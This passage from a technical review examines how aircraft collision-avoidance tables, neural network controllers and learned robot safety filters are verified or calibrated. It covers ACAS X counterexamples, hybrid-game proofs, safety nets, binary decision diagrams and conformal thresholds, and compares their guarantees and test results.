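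The last row has by far the largest effect. The proof must cover anything a pilot might do before reacting, so it must allow the aircraft to accelerate in the wrong direction for the whole delay. At g/2, the aircraft would be descending at 80 ft/s when the pilot starts to climb. Jeannin and colleagues note that this may be unrealistic. As with RSS, the proof holds for any value but does not help engineers choose one.

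### Comparing the safe regions with the table

The score table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, too many for a theorem prover to handle directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead compared the table's choice with the safe regions at every grid point, where the scores are stored. There were 648,591,384,375 points, counting all combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. A later run on ten 48-core computers took about eight days.

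With a pilot delay of 3 s, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no safe alternative. This figure overstates the share proved safe because it includes points where no advisory was safe. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table issued an advisory outside its safe region although another advisory was safe. Jeannin and colleagues' 2016 paper limits the check to the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was already active, and still reports about 15 billion counterexamples, between 7% and 8% of those points.

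The number of counterexamples is also a poor measure of danger, because a state stops being a counterexample once it has no provably safe advisory left. If the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2 before responding, lengthening the delay from zero to 5 s slightly reduces the number of counterexamples, from 15.45 to 15.33 billion, while the number of states with no provably safe advisory rises from 10.4 to 13.5 billion.

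In one counterexample, the own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher, descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the horizontal distance is closing at 200 ft/s. Without an advisory, the two would cross in height after about 10 s, while still 1,900 ft apart horizontally, and the own aircraft would be over 400 ft above the intruder when that distance fell to 500 ft. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once at g/4, the own aircraft rises only another 68 ft. The intruder is then just 95 ft above it when the horizontal distance reaches 500 ft, so following the advice causes an NMAC that would not otherwise have happened. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues found that a major cause of a similar case was the table's inaccurate estimate of the time to closest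 approach.

In other counterexamples, the table does not alert soon enough. In one, the own aircraft is climbing at 10,000 ft/min towards an intruder 800 ft above, with about 7 s left before they are in horizontal conflict, and the table selects "clear of conflict". It can next alert 1 s later, and the pilot needs another 3 s to respond, by which time even a descent is too late.

The comparison assumes perfect sensors and covers only grid points. ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, so an advisory that is not the best at any corner of a grid cell can still be the best in the middle of the cell. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table and do not claim to have verified it.

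### Advisories that a later one can rescue

When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the ACAS X engineers, the engineers objected that the safe regions were too restrictive. The system deliberately begins an encounter with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", or with none at all, and issues a stronger one only if necessary. The initial advisory may be unsafe if the pilot follows it forever, but there is still time to change it.

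They therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or can still be made safe by a later one. The later advisory has the same role as a gate's fallback controller.

The method for finding safeable states calculates the lowest and highest paths the own aircraft might take under the first advisory. This requires new assumptions about how far pilots might exceed the advisory, with typical limits of g/2 for acceleration and 10,000 ft/min for vertical speed. If the first advisory is to climb, it counts as safeable when either the strongest climb advisory would clear the intruder from the end of the lowest path or the strongest descent advisory would clear it from the end of the highest path.

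This removes most of the counterexamples. If the pilot starts to follow the first advisory after 5 s and the second after 7 s, 32 million remain when the pilot flies steadily during the delay, and 899 million remain when the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2. The higher figure is about 0.14% of the grid points. These cases are more serious than the earlier ones because, under the model's assumptions, a safe choice existed and the table's advice may have eliminated it.

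In one of them, the own aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and an intruder 300 ft above and 1,500 ft away is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The own aircraft can descend at no more than 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps closing from above. They close at only 90 ft/s horizontally and stay within horizontal range for 7 s, long enough for the intruder to come within 100 ft vertically. An initial advisory to climb, or just to stop descending, would have left the own aircraft able to avoid the intruder.

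The safeable conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They fix the second advisory in advance, while the real system chooses it later, when the pilot's response is known. Some flagged states may therefore be harmless.

### When the intruder manoeuvres as well

All of these regions are based on the assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. This is often reasonable, but a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching may well turn, climb or descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

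Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model the encounter as a game between two pilots. The ownship pilot chooses an acceleration after receiving the advisory but before knowing what the intruder will do. The intruder then chooses an acceleration, up to a limit $c$, and both aircraft move. The theorems state that the ownship pilot has a winning strategy from every state in the safe region, meaning a way to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whatever the intruder does within its limits. Some models let the intruder change its vertical speed, one lets it change direction horizontally, and the most complex ones allow a second advisory.

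The limit $c$ on the intruder's vertical acceleration is another floor on conservativeness. Suppose again that both aircraft are level at the same height, and that the own pilot responds at once at g/4. If the intruder flies straight, the own aircraft is 100 ft higher after 5.6 s. If the intruder can climb after it at g/8, they separate at half the acceleration and take 7.1 s to reach 100 ft. At 3g/16, it takes 10 s. As $c$ approaches the own aircraft's acceleration, the required distance grows without limit, and an intruder that can accelerate harder than the own aircraft can always force a conflict. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore require a limit on the intruder's acceleration and suggest that it could be based on the intruder's aircraft type.

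The guarantee is also weaker. For an intruder in straight flight, *any* response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. In the game, the proof shows only that *some* compliant response does, and it may have to be stronger than the minimum the advisory requires. For example, an aircraft climbing at a steady 1,500 ft/min does not gain height on an intruder that has reached the same climb rate.

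### From a proved envelope to a property of the network

The safe regions apply to any source of advisories, including a neural network. VerSAILLE, the method introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses them to check a network before it flies. From a proved control envelope, it derives a ModelPlex monitor like the one for car-following. Instead of evaluating this formula for each decision in flight, VerSAILLE turns it into a question about the whole network:

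$$\text{state in the proved invariant} \;\rightarrow\; \text{network's decision satisfies the monitor.}$$

If this holds for every possible input, the network refines the envelope and inherits its safety proof, which has no time limit.

The boundaries of the safe regions are partly parabolas, but the fast tools for checking networks accept only linear conditions. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, splits the input space into pieces and replaces each curve with straight-line approximations, so that an existing tool can search each piece. The approximation can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curves. This required about 19,000 queries for VerticalCAS, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

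The study covers eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks and considers intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 s left before a possible NMAC.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions containing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 |
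| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 |

Verifying each network took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. The method found every unsafe region within these limits, so engineers know where to retrain the network or where a fallback has to take over. The exact check was also necessary, because approximation alone could not prove the network for "do not climb" safe.

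In one counterexample, the network changes the advisory from a 1,500 ft/min climb to a descent at the same rate, and an NMAC follows 6 s later. Such a late reversal is dangerous because it leaves the aircraft close to the height where it began. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min that reverses at g/3 without delay first rises another 29 ft, and after 6 s it is only about 34 ft below where the reversal began. If it had kept climbing, it would have been 150 ft above that height.

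"Safe" in the table has a narrow meaning. The study uses the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues' first theorem, in which the pilot responds at once, so the result does not cover the 5 s delay. The study also ignores "clear of conflict", so a network could pass even if it gave no alert when one was needed. For intruders that are climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks listed as safe.

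### Checks on inputs and outputs, and checks with a time limit

Earlier methods solve easier problems. Reluplex was the first solver of its kind built specifically for deep neural networks, and its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Each property relates the network's inputs to its outputs. For example, a property might be that the network never advises a left turn when the intruder is close on the left. Reluplex can prove this for every input in a chosen region, which testing cannot do. But these properties do not describe how the aircraft moves after the advice, so a network that satisfies all ten could still steer the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable decisions. According to Christensen and colleagues, the computation also grows exponentially with network size.

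Time-bounded reachability analysis accounts for the aircraft's motion. It calculates a set containing every state the aircraft could reach under the network's control and checks that none of them is an NMAC. The guarantee covers only the simulated period, usually some seconds of flight. This may be enough for a short encounter but not for adaptive cruise control, where safety should not depend on the length of the trip. The calculated set must also be larger than the true one to be sure of containing it, and the errors accumulate, so the analysis may be unable to verify a safe network near the edge of the safe region. VerSAILLE avoids this because the theorem prover has already accounted for the motion.

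### Safety nets

Another approach, called a "safety net", keeps the network but adds a small table with the original advisory for every input at which the network might be wrong. At each step, a check module looks in the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The module is therefore a gate that falls back on the original table's advisories, but this approach does not prove anything about collisions.

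Damour and colleagues proposed the design for ACAS Xu in 2021. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided a reduced input space, with fixed aircraft speeds, into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. The safety net stored the boxes where the tools could not confirm agreement. The networks took up 122 to 218 MB, and the stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB.

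Christensen and colleagues studied how the total size depends on the network's design. A more accurate network leaves fewer errors to store, but a bigger network takes up more memory. They varied the number of layers, the nodes per layer, the activation function (which determines how each node responds to its input) and the output format, and trained each design five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Small networks trained to name only the best advisory typically left less than a tenth as many errors as those trained to reproduce every score.

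| System | Networks | Stored entries | Total | Average agreement of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VerticalCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point whatever the network's design, so a poor network increases memory use without affecting correctness. A decision takes less than 0.1 ms on a workstation, far below the one-second cycle of ACAS X.

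Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, which makes the memory saving look more impressive than it is, because the open-source systems are much smaller than ACAS X. A list of the best advisory at each of VerticalCAS's roughly 36.5 million grid points, at one byte per point, would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the safety net's size. For HorizontalCAS, the list would take about 2 MiB. Much of the excess comes from the way the software stores the entries, at about 280 bytes each for VerticalCAS, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce that system to about 20 MiB. The full ACAS X has many more states, but they do not measure a safety net of that size.

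The two versions also guarantee different things. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover continuous regions, whereas Christensen and colleagues checked only grid points and round each measured state to the nearest one. Their guarantee therefore holds for the rounded state, and they leave checking the space between grid points to later work.

### Encoding the table exactly

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) first compared five of the 45 early ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table at every relevant grid point to test how well the networks reproduce it. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where its output was "clear of conflict", but in only 57.44% to 69.95% of states where its output was a turn.

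An average can hide this. If 95% of states needed no action, a network that was right in 98% of those and in 58% of the rest would still score 96% overall. The disagreements are concentrated where small changes in position alter the advice, which is also where the advice matters most. A disagreement does not necessarily lead to a collision, since a strong left turn may work as well as a weak one. The test covers five networks from one early set, so it does not show how the newer HorizontalCAS networks perform in the states that need a turn.

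Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams, which resemble flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, with identical parts stored only once. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables covers nearly 90 million states, each identified by 30 bits. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the researchers number them so that consecutive values differ by only one bit, which allows more parts of the diagram to be merged. Changing the order of the questions can also shrink the diagram. For one table, it cut the number of nodes from 902,180 to 483,638.

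The resulting diagram matches the table's advisory in every state, without a neural network or a list of exceptions. The researchers also confirmed that exactly one advisory applies in each state. Engineers can check a rule by combining the diagram with a second one that describes forbidden decisions. The combination contains every state in which the table breaks the rule, so if it is empty, the table never breaks the rule.

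The diagram keeps only the winning advisory and discards the scores, so it cannot interpolate between grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point, in which case the scores are not needed. Christensen and colleagues state that the original implementations interpolate. If they do, a diagram that matches the original at every grid point could still give different advice in flight.

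### Agreement with the table and absence of collisions

| Method | What it establishes | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe regions (Jeannin and colleagues) | A safe advisory, if followed, prevents an NMAC | All future time, intruder flying straight |
| Hybrid games (Cleaveland and colleagues) | Some response prevents an NMAC | All future time in the main models, intruder within limits |
| VerSAILLE | The network's advisories prevent an NMAC | All future time, level intruder, immediate response |
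| Time-bounded reachability | The network causes no NMAC | A limited time |
| Reluplex | The network has a chosen property | Every input in a chosen region |
| Safety net (Christensen and colleagues) | The system agrees with the table | Grid points |
| Decision diagram (Boniol and colleagues) | The diagram agrees with the table | Grid points |

Agreement with the table is useful to a certification authority that has already accepted it, because the compressed version then needs no new argument about collisions. But if the table contains an error like the "do not climb" counterexample, a safety net returns the same bad advice and passes every test for agreement. A network may also differ from the table in thousands of states and still prevent every avoidable NMAC, but engineers can show this only with a proof that includes the motion of both aircraft.

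A gate can combine the two kinds of evidence. Jeannin and colleagues and the ACAS X team discussed three ways to do this. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when computing the table, add the safe regions to the corrections that ACAS X already applies to its scores in flight, or check the final advisory with a runtime monitor and replace it if necessary. The monitor would work equally well with a neural network.

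Such a gate also needs a rule for states in which no advisory passes the check. The comparison had more than 10 billion such grid points. Refusing every advisory there would leave the pilot with no advice in the most dangerous encounters, so the gate would have to let the highest-scoring advisory through without a safety guarantee. Its designers would also have to decide whether to require safe advisories or only safeable ones. Requiring safe ones would make the gate override many of the mild early advisories that the ACAS X engineers chose to avoid disturbing pilots.

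## Experiments in which data or a learned policy sets the gate's parameter

The proofs described so far hold for whatever parameter values the designers choose. Some researchers set these values automatically. They either train a tuner that adjusts a parameter while the robot moves, or measure the errors in the gate's own predictions and derive a threshold from them. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations.

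### A learned tuner for the decay rate

Mohammad and Bezzo (2025), in *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained a tuner for $\alpha$, the decay rate that limits how fast a robot may use up its safety margin. Their robot, a small wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner, has to cross cluttered spaces it has never seen. They argue that no single value suits a whole route, because a low $\alpha$ can leave the robot stuck at the entrance to a narrow corridor and a high one can bring it too close to obstacles.

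The tuner is a neural network that receives, in each control cycle, the robot's speed and heading, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, the current margin and the progress along the route. It outputs how fast $\alpha$ should rise or fall. It learns by trial and error, with a reward that grows with distance from obstacles and with progress, and shrinks if the tuner changes $\alpha$ abruptly, moves it outside a set interval or breaks the barrier condition. It trained in 40 simulated worlds in turn, with five runs in each.

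Mohammad and Bezzo then tested it with two conventional controllers in 50 other worlds, again with five runs in each. The first controller plans 15 steps ahead and applies the barrier condition to the whole plan. The second corrects only the current deviation from the planned path, and the gate adjusts its commands one at a time.

| Setting | Success with the planning controller | Success with the simpler controller |
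|---|---|---|
| No barrier condition | 71% | 65% |
| Fixed $\alpha$ | 78% (at 0.5) | 68% (at 4) |
| Learned $\alpha$ | 98% (between 0.025 and 0.5) | 72% (between 1.5 and 8) |

The planning controller did at least as well with the tuner as with the fixed setting in all 50 worlds. A failure can be a collision or a deadlock, and the paper reports only the combined rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain of 20 percentage points came from fewer collisions and how much from fewer deadlocks. Mohammad and Bezzo think the simpler controller gained less because its gate accounts for only the nearest obstacle at the current moment.

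### An upper limit chosen by trial

The upper end of the interval is the least cautious setting the tuner may choose, so it serves as the minimum conservativeness setting. Mohammad and Bezzo chose this limit, 0.5, from experience. The planning controller was too cautious at 0.025, while at 0.5 the barrier barely changed its commands but still made it safer. They give no proof that the gate is safe at 0.5, and the robot failed in 22% of runs with $\alpha$ fixed at that value. In one run they illustrate, the robot crashed because no available action still met the barrier condition.

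The interval's upper end is also 16 times higher for the simpler controller, though the robot and barrier function are the same. A proven minimum would depend on the robot's brakes and steering and would hold for any controller, so the interval seems to show which values worked with each controller rather than what the robot can do safely.

The argument that any setting above a proved floor is safe therefore doesn't apply here. The safety comes from the tuner. If the tuner stopped working and left $\alpha$ at 0.5, where each run starts, the success rate would presumably fall back to about 78%. The tuner also raises $\alpha$ at some narrow openings, because a low value would stop the robot from getting through. This loosens the gate where the robot has the least room, and only the tuner's training supports that choice.

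Even the interval may not be a hard limit. Mohammad and Bezzo describe enforcing it only through the penalty in the reward, which makes values outside the interval rarer but doesn't rule them out. A designer who has a proved floor can enforce it with one line of code in the gate that replaces any higher value of $\alpha$ with the floor.

The tuner also ran on two real robots without further training. The wheeled robot followed a winding path and crossed a room full of obstacles, and Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, reached a goal in a narrow office corridor. Both crashed when they ran without the barrier. These were demonstrations without reported failure rates, and the obstacles did not move.

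### Checking a new value before using it

A tuner that outputs a parameter directly can be confidently wrong in a situation unlike its training, and its mistake changes the gate that should protect against mistakes. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, therefore use neural networks to judge candidate values instead of producing them. At each update, their method works as follows:

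1. It draws a batch of candidates close to the current setting and discards any whose safe set does not contain the robot's current state.
2. Three separately trained networks predict, for each remaining candidate, how dangerous the coming trajectory would be and how long the robot would spend making little progress.
3. It discards candidates on which the networks disagree too much, since disagreement suggests an unfamiliar situation.
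4. For each network, it averages the worst 5% of the predicted range of risk, and keeps a candidate only if all three averages are below a limit.
5. It applies the candidate with the best predicted progress.

The safety argument requires a candidate to meet the barrier condition along the whole predicted path for a time $T$. If the gate always switches to another such candidate before $T$ runs out, the checks together cover the entire journey. However, nothing guarantees that a suitable candidate will exist at the next update. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter avoids this problem because each of its plans ends in a known safe set. Kim and colleagues use such a set to label their training data, but they do not assume that the robot has one during operation. Simulating every candidate would also take too long, so in practice the check relies on networks that estimate the simulation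 results.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with a cautious fixed setting and an aggressive one in 100 simulated runs per machine. They counted a run as failed if the machine hit something or if no action met the barrier condition. The times are averages over the runs that reached the goal.

| Simulated machine | Cautious fixed setting | Aggressive fixed setting | Checked adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
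| Wheeled robot | 0% failed, 31.1 s | 39% failed, 10.3 s | 0% failed, 10.8 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 1% failed, 29.2 s | 4% failed, 11.6 s | 0% failed, 16.8 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0% failed, 24.6 s | 21% failed, 12.5 s | 0% failed, 15.1 s |
| Car-like vehicle among moving obstacles | 0% failed, 19.9 s | 84% failed, 4.2 s | 1% failed, 9.8 s |

In every test, the adapted setting was either safer than the cautious one or almost as safe, and it took between a third and two thirds as long. As with Miller and colleagues' switching networks, no failures in 100 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The aggressive setting looks faster than it is because its average time excludes runs that crashed, which were probably the harder ones.

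The check is limited by the information the networks receive. In another version of the method, the networks received data on only the closest obstacles, while the tests for disagreement and risk stayed the same. This version failed in 11% of runs with the wheeled robot and 11% of runs with the planar quadrotor. The networks' predictions could agree and still be wrong about an obstacle missing from all their inputs.

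BarrierNet, which learns its barrier settings and applies them without such a check, failed in 75% of the runs with the car-like vehicle. It also learns the driving commands, so the missing check may explain only part of this result.

Parwana and Panagou developed a third approach, rate-tunable barrier functions. According to Kim and colleagues, these set conditions on how fast the parameters may change, so that at least one action continues to satisfy all the barriers. The limit described earlier on how fast a gate may tighten applies the same idea to a single barrier. The conditions apply at each moment, so the gate does not need a predicted trajectory. But Kim and colleagues, who include Panagou, consider it an open problem to construct suitable update rules systematically. Mohammad and Bezzo say that adaptive methods of this kind have run only in simulation, because they need extra signals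 that are hard to design.

### Turning past errors into a threshold

Engineers can also calibrate the gate instead of training a tuner. They measure how wrong a learned prediction has been and add a margin to cover such errors. They usually do this with conformal prediction, which works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

Suppose an engineer has measured 99 prediction errors on data that the network did not see in training, and wants a bound for the next error. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of being the smallest, the largest or anything in between. It exceeds the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors only if it is among the ten largest of the 100. The chance of that is 10%, so the 90th smallest error bounds the next one with 90% probability. For $n$ errors and a tolerated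 error rate $\delta$, the bound is the error with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

counted from the smallest.

As with the calibrated filters described earlier, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors per set, about 6% of sets give a bound that covers fewer than 85% of new errors. A larger set reduces this risk, but no amount of data helps if the calibration errors and new errors are not exchangeable, as when the first come from dry roads and the second from ice.

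In a reachability filter, the switching threshold has to be at least as large as the most the computed value can exceed the safety margin the fallback achieves. For a learned value function, that amount is usually unknown. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, replace it with a conformal bound. They pick a random state from each of many simulated runs, run the fallback from there, and record how far the network's value was above the margin achieved. If the value was below the margin, they record an error of zero. They then use the conformal bound on these errors as the threshold. An action with a predicted value of 1.0 passes the gate when the threshold is 0.87, but triggers the fallback when it is 1.04.

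Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The controller drives straight ahead and ignores both other vehicles. On its own, it hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. The researchers trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights, calibrated each on 10,000 states at a tolerated rate of 6%, and ran 50 trials with each. The violation rate fell to between 2% and 22%, depending on the value function.

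They also combined the five value functions into one gate, which passes an action if at least one of them rates it safe after subtracting its own threshold. Otherwise, the gate uses the fallback belonging to the value function with the highest result. The combined gate had violations in 4% of runs, close to the rate for the best single value function, although one of the five had violations in 22% of runs on its own. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than those of its members, because each member's bound fails for up to 6% of states and choosing the highest of five could raise that to as much as 30%.

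### From a single state to a whole run

The tolerated failure rate of 6% applies to one randomly chosen state. A run in this test can last 200 steps, so even with perfect calibration, the bound may fail about 12 times in a run of that length. Most of these failures are harmless because the car is not close to anything, but one at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

Calibrating the gate also changes the states it encounters. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration states with the threshold at zero. Once they raise it, the fallback takes over earlier and the car passes through different states, so the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors. They acknowledge this and add a second stage, in which they run the finished gate in new simulations and count the runs with a violation. If $k$ of $N$ runs have a violation, the next run is safe with probability at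 least $(N-k)/(N+1)$, averaged over possible sets of test runs.

The combined gate's 2 violations in 50 runs would give 94%. At a 95% confidence level, such a test could rule out only violation rates above about 12%. This guarantee is the more useful of the two because it applies to whole runs and does not depend on the quality of the value function. It still assumes that future runs start from the same range of situations as the test runs.

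In *AnySafe*, the user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table, and the filter keeps the predicted situation sufficiently different from it. Conformal prediction sets how similar the two may become, using pairs of situations that a person has labelled as similar. At a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the filter should recognise at least 90% of the situations that the person would call a failure.

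This guarantee covers recognising a failure but not avoiding it. The filter applies the calibrated threshold to a learned value function, and the paper assumes that this function's errors are small. Checking this assumption would require knowing which states are truly unsafe. The design does let the user change the threshold without retraining the filter.

Kim and colleagues also use conformal prediction, to set the threshold for disagreement between their networks. They calibrated it on 200,000 simulated trajectories for each machine, so that at least 95% of trajectories from familiar conditions pass. This limits how often the gate mistakenly rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts a dangerous setting.

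### A threshold that adapts during operation

A threshold calibrated before use stays the same when conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* introduces Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which continues to calibrate while the machine is running. At each step, the gate predicts the safety value of an action, and one step later it compares this prediction with an updated estimate based on the new camera image. It stores the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic and uses past errors to set an allowance $q$. The controller's action passes only if its predicted value is above

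$$q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,l,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold chosen by the user, $l$ is the current distance to the nearest obstacle and $\gamma$ is a constant slightly below one.

The allowance $q$ depends on a working error rate that changes at every step. If the latest prediction was too optimistic by more than $q$, the rate falls and $q$ rises. If not, the rate goes up and $q$ shrinks. In formula form,

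$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \lambda(\delta - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated rate, $\lambda$ determines the speed of adaptation and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise.

The first test used a simulated car that steers between two obstacles towards a goal, using an overhead view of the scene. The researchers set $\delta$ to 0.2, $\lambda$ to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, and averaged the results over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. In some runs, they disturbed the speed, the steering or both. The value function was trained without these disturbances.

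| Conditions | Unsafe steps per run, no gate | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Varying speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Varying steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal every time. The adaptive gate used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed one. "Unsafe" means that the learned value function was below 0.1, so the table does not count collisions.

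The theorem bounds the same quantity in the long run. Actions that the gate passes lead to a value below $\varepsilon$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of all steps, which is one step in five in this test. The gate did far better than that, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will do so again. The theorem also does not specify when the bad steps occur, so it does not guarantee that any particular run is safe.

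### What happens after a quiet period

A gate that adapts to its errors can become too permissive during a run without errors. With the values from the car test, each step without an error raises the working rate by 0.01 and each error lowers it by 0.04. If the rate starts at 0.2, five errors in a row bring it to zero, and the gate then switches to the fallback regardless of the prediction. After 80 steps without an error, the rate reaches 1, and it then takes 25 errors in a row to bring it to zero.

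The update rule has no upper limit either. Unless the software adds one, 500 steps without an error would raise the rate from 0.2 to 5.2, and about 105 errors would have to follow before $q$ could rise above zero again. The rate would climb this far only if the value function never overestimated safety during those 500 steps, for example because it is too pessimistic in open areas. Capping the rate at 1 would be a simple fix.

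The gate limits how far the threshold can fall because $q$ cannot be negative. When the car is at least $\varepsilon$ away from the nearest obstacle, the remaining terms add up to at least $\varepsilon$, so the adaptive gate is never less cautious than a gate with a fixed threshold of $\varepsilon$. The user's $\varepsilon$ acts as a conservativeness floor, but the researchers set it to 0.1 because that value best balanced safety and reaching the goal in tests with the fixed gate. The fixed gate still had unsafe steps at that value, so a long quiet period can return the car to a setting with known failures.

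The other methods limit relaxation in different ways. Tabbara and colleagues' thresholds and those of *AnySafe* stay constant after calibration, which prevents relaxation but also any response to a change in the weather. Kim and colleagues choose their candidates from a fixed interval and check each one again, however uneventful the journey has been. Mohammad and Bezzo's tuner is limited only by its interval and has no rule that depends on past errors.

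### When more caution makes results worse

In the car-like vehicle's test, the vehicle had no collisions with the cautious setting, but in 15% of runs it did not reach its goal in the time allowed. Kim and colleagues report that cautious settings also delayed landing in a single simulated flight of an aircraft that cruises like an aeroplane and lands like a helicopter. With those settings, the aircraft pitched up to slow down before an obstacle, made a large detour in height and took 13.45 s to land. With adapted settings, it passed beneath the obstacle and landed after 9.95 s, while with aggressive settings it crashed.

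More caution can add time and reduce usefulness, and Tabbara and colleagues' results raise the possibility that it can also reduce safety. The table lists their five value functions in order of threshold.

| Switching threshold | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 2% |
| 1.04 | 4% |
| 1.16 | 6% |
| 1.61 | 8% |
| 2.37 | 22% |

The gates that intervened earliest had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold activated the fallback too often. The fallback learned mainly from situations in which the controller was about to enter danger, and a high threshold activates it much earlier, in situations that were rare in its training. But a high threshold also results from large errors in the value function, and a poor value function tends to come with a poor fallback. The table does not distinguish between these two explanations.

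Tabbara and colleagues ran a better test by changing the threshold while keeping the same value function. Violations did not fall steadily as the gate became more cautious. The researchers attributed this to unfamiliar situations and the small number of trials. With 50 runs, a single run changes a rate by two percentage points, so chance could explain many of the differences.

The mechanism is plausible in any case, but its effect depends on whether engineers have proved that the fallback keeps the machine safe. A more cautious setting gives the fallback more time in control. With a proven fallback, this can only slow the machine down, but if the fallback is another trained network, it replaces one unproved controller with another.

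A second test of Adaptive Conformal Filtering shows how much a learned fallback can worsen results. A simulated car used camera images to reach as many goals as it could in 1,000 steps among fixed and movable obstacles. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is below zero. Results are averaged over 25 runs.

| Gate | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
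| None | 287 | none | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, tolerated rate 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, tolerated rate 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, tolerated rate 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

With any of these gates, the car reached about 80% fewer goals. The adaptive gate at 50% had fewer than half as many unsafe steps as the fixed gate. Both used the fallback equally often, so the reduction came from better-timed interventions rather than more frequent ones.

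Mohammad and Bezzo's robot study involves two problems with opposite causes. Deadlock comes from too much caution, when the barrier condition blocks every way forward. The crash with no allowed action came from too little caution, because the robot had approached so closely that its motors could not meet the condition. Lowering $\alpha$ earlier would have prevented that crash, but lowering it at the last moment would have made the condition even harder to meet.

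### From small robots to cars and aircraft

None of the numbers in these experiments can serve as a minimum setting for a road vehicle or an airliner, because a decay rate of 0.5 or a threshold of 0.87 depends on the machine, the fallback and how the designers measure the margin. The comparisons between methods carry over better, though the tests leave out much of what makes traffic and flight dangerous. One such comparison found that a setting suited to the situation can let the machine run much faster than a cautious fixed setting does, at a similar failure rate.

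The largest gap in these experiments is the behavior of other road users. Mohammad and Bezzo's obstacles do not move. In the test of the car-like vehicle, the moving obstacles keep a constant speed and direction, and the vehicle knows their positions exactly. In Tabbara and colleagues' overtaking test, both other vehicles hold their speed. None of the calibration data therefore includes a lead vehicle that brakes suddenly, which is the case the RSS distance formula is based on. A threshold set from such data gives no assurance for that case, however many examples the data contains.

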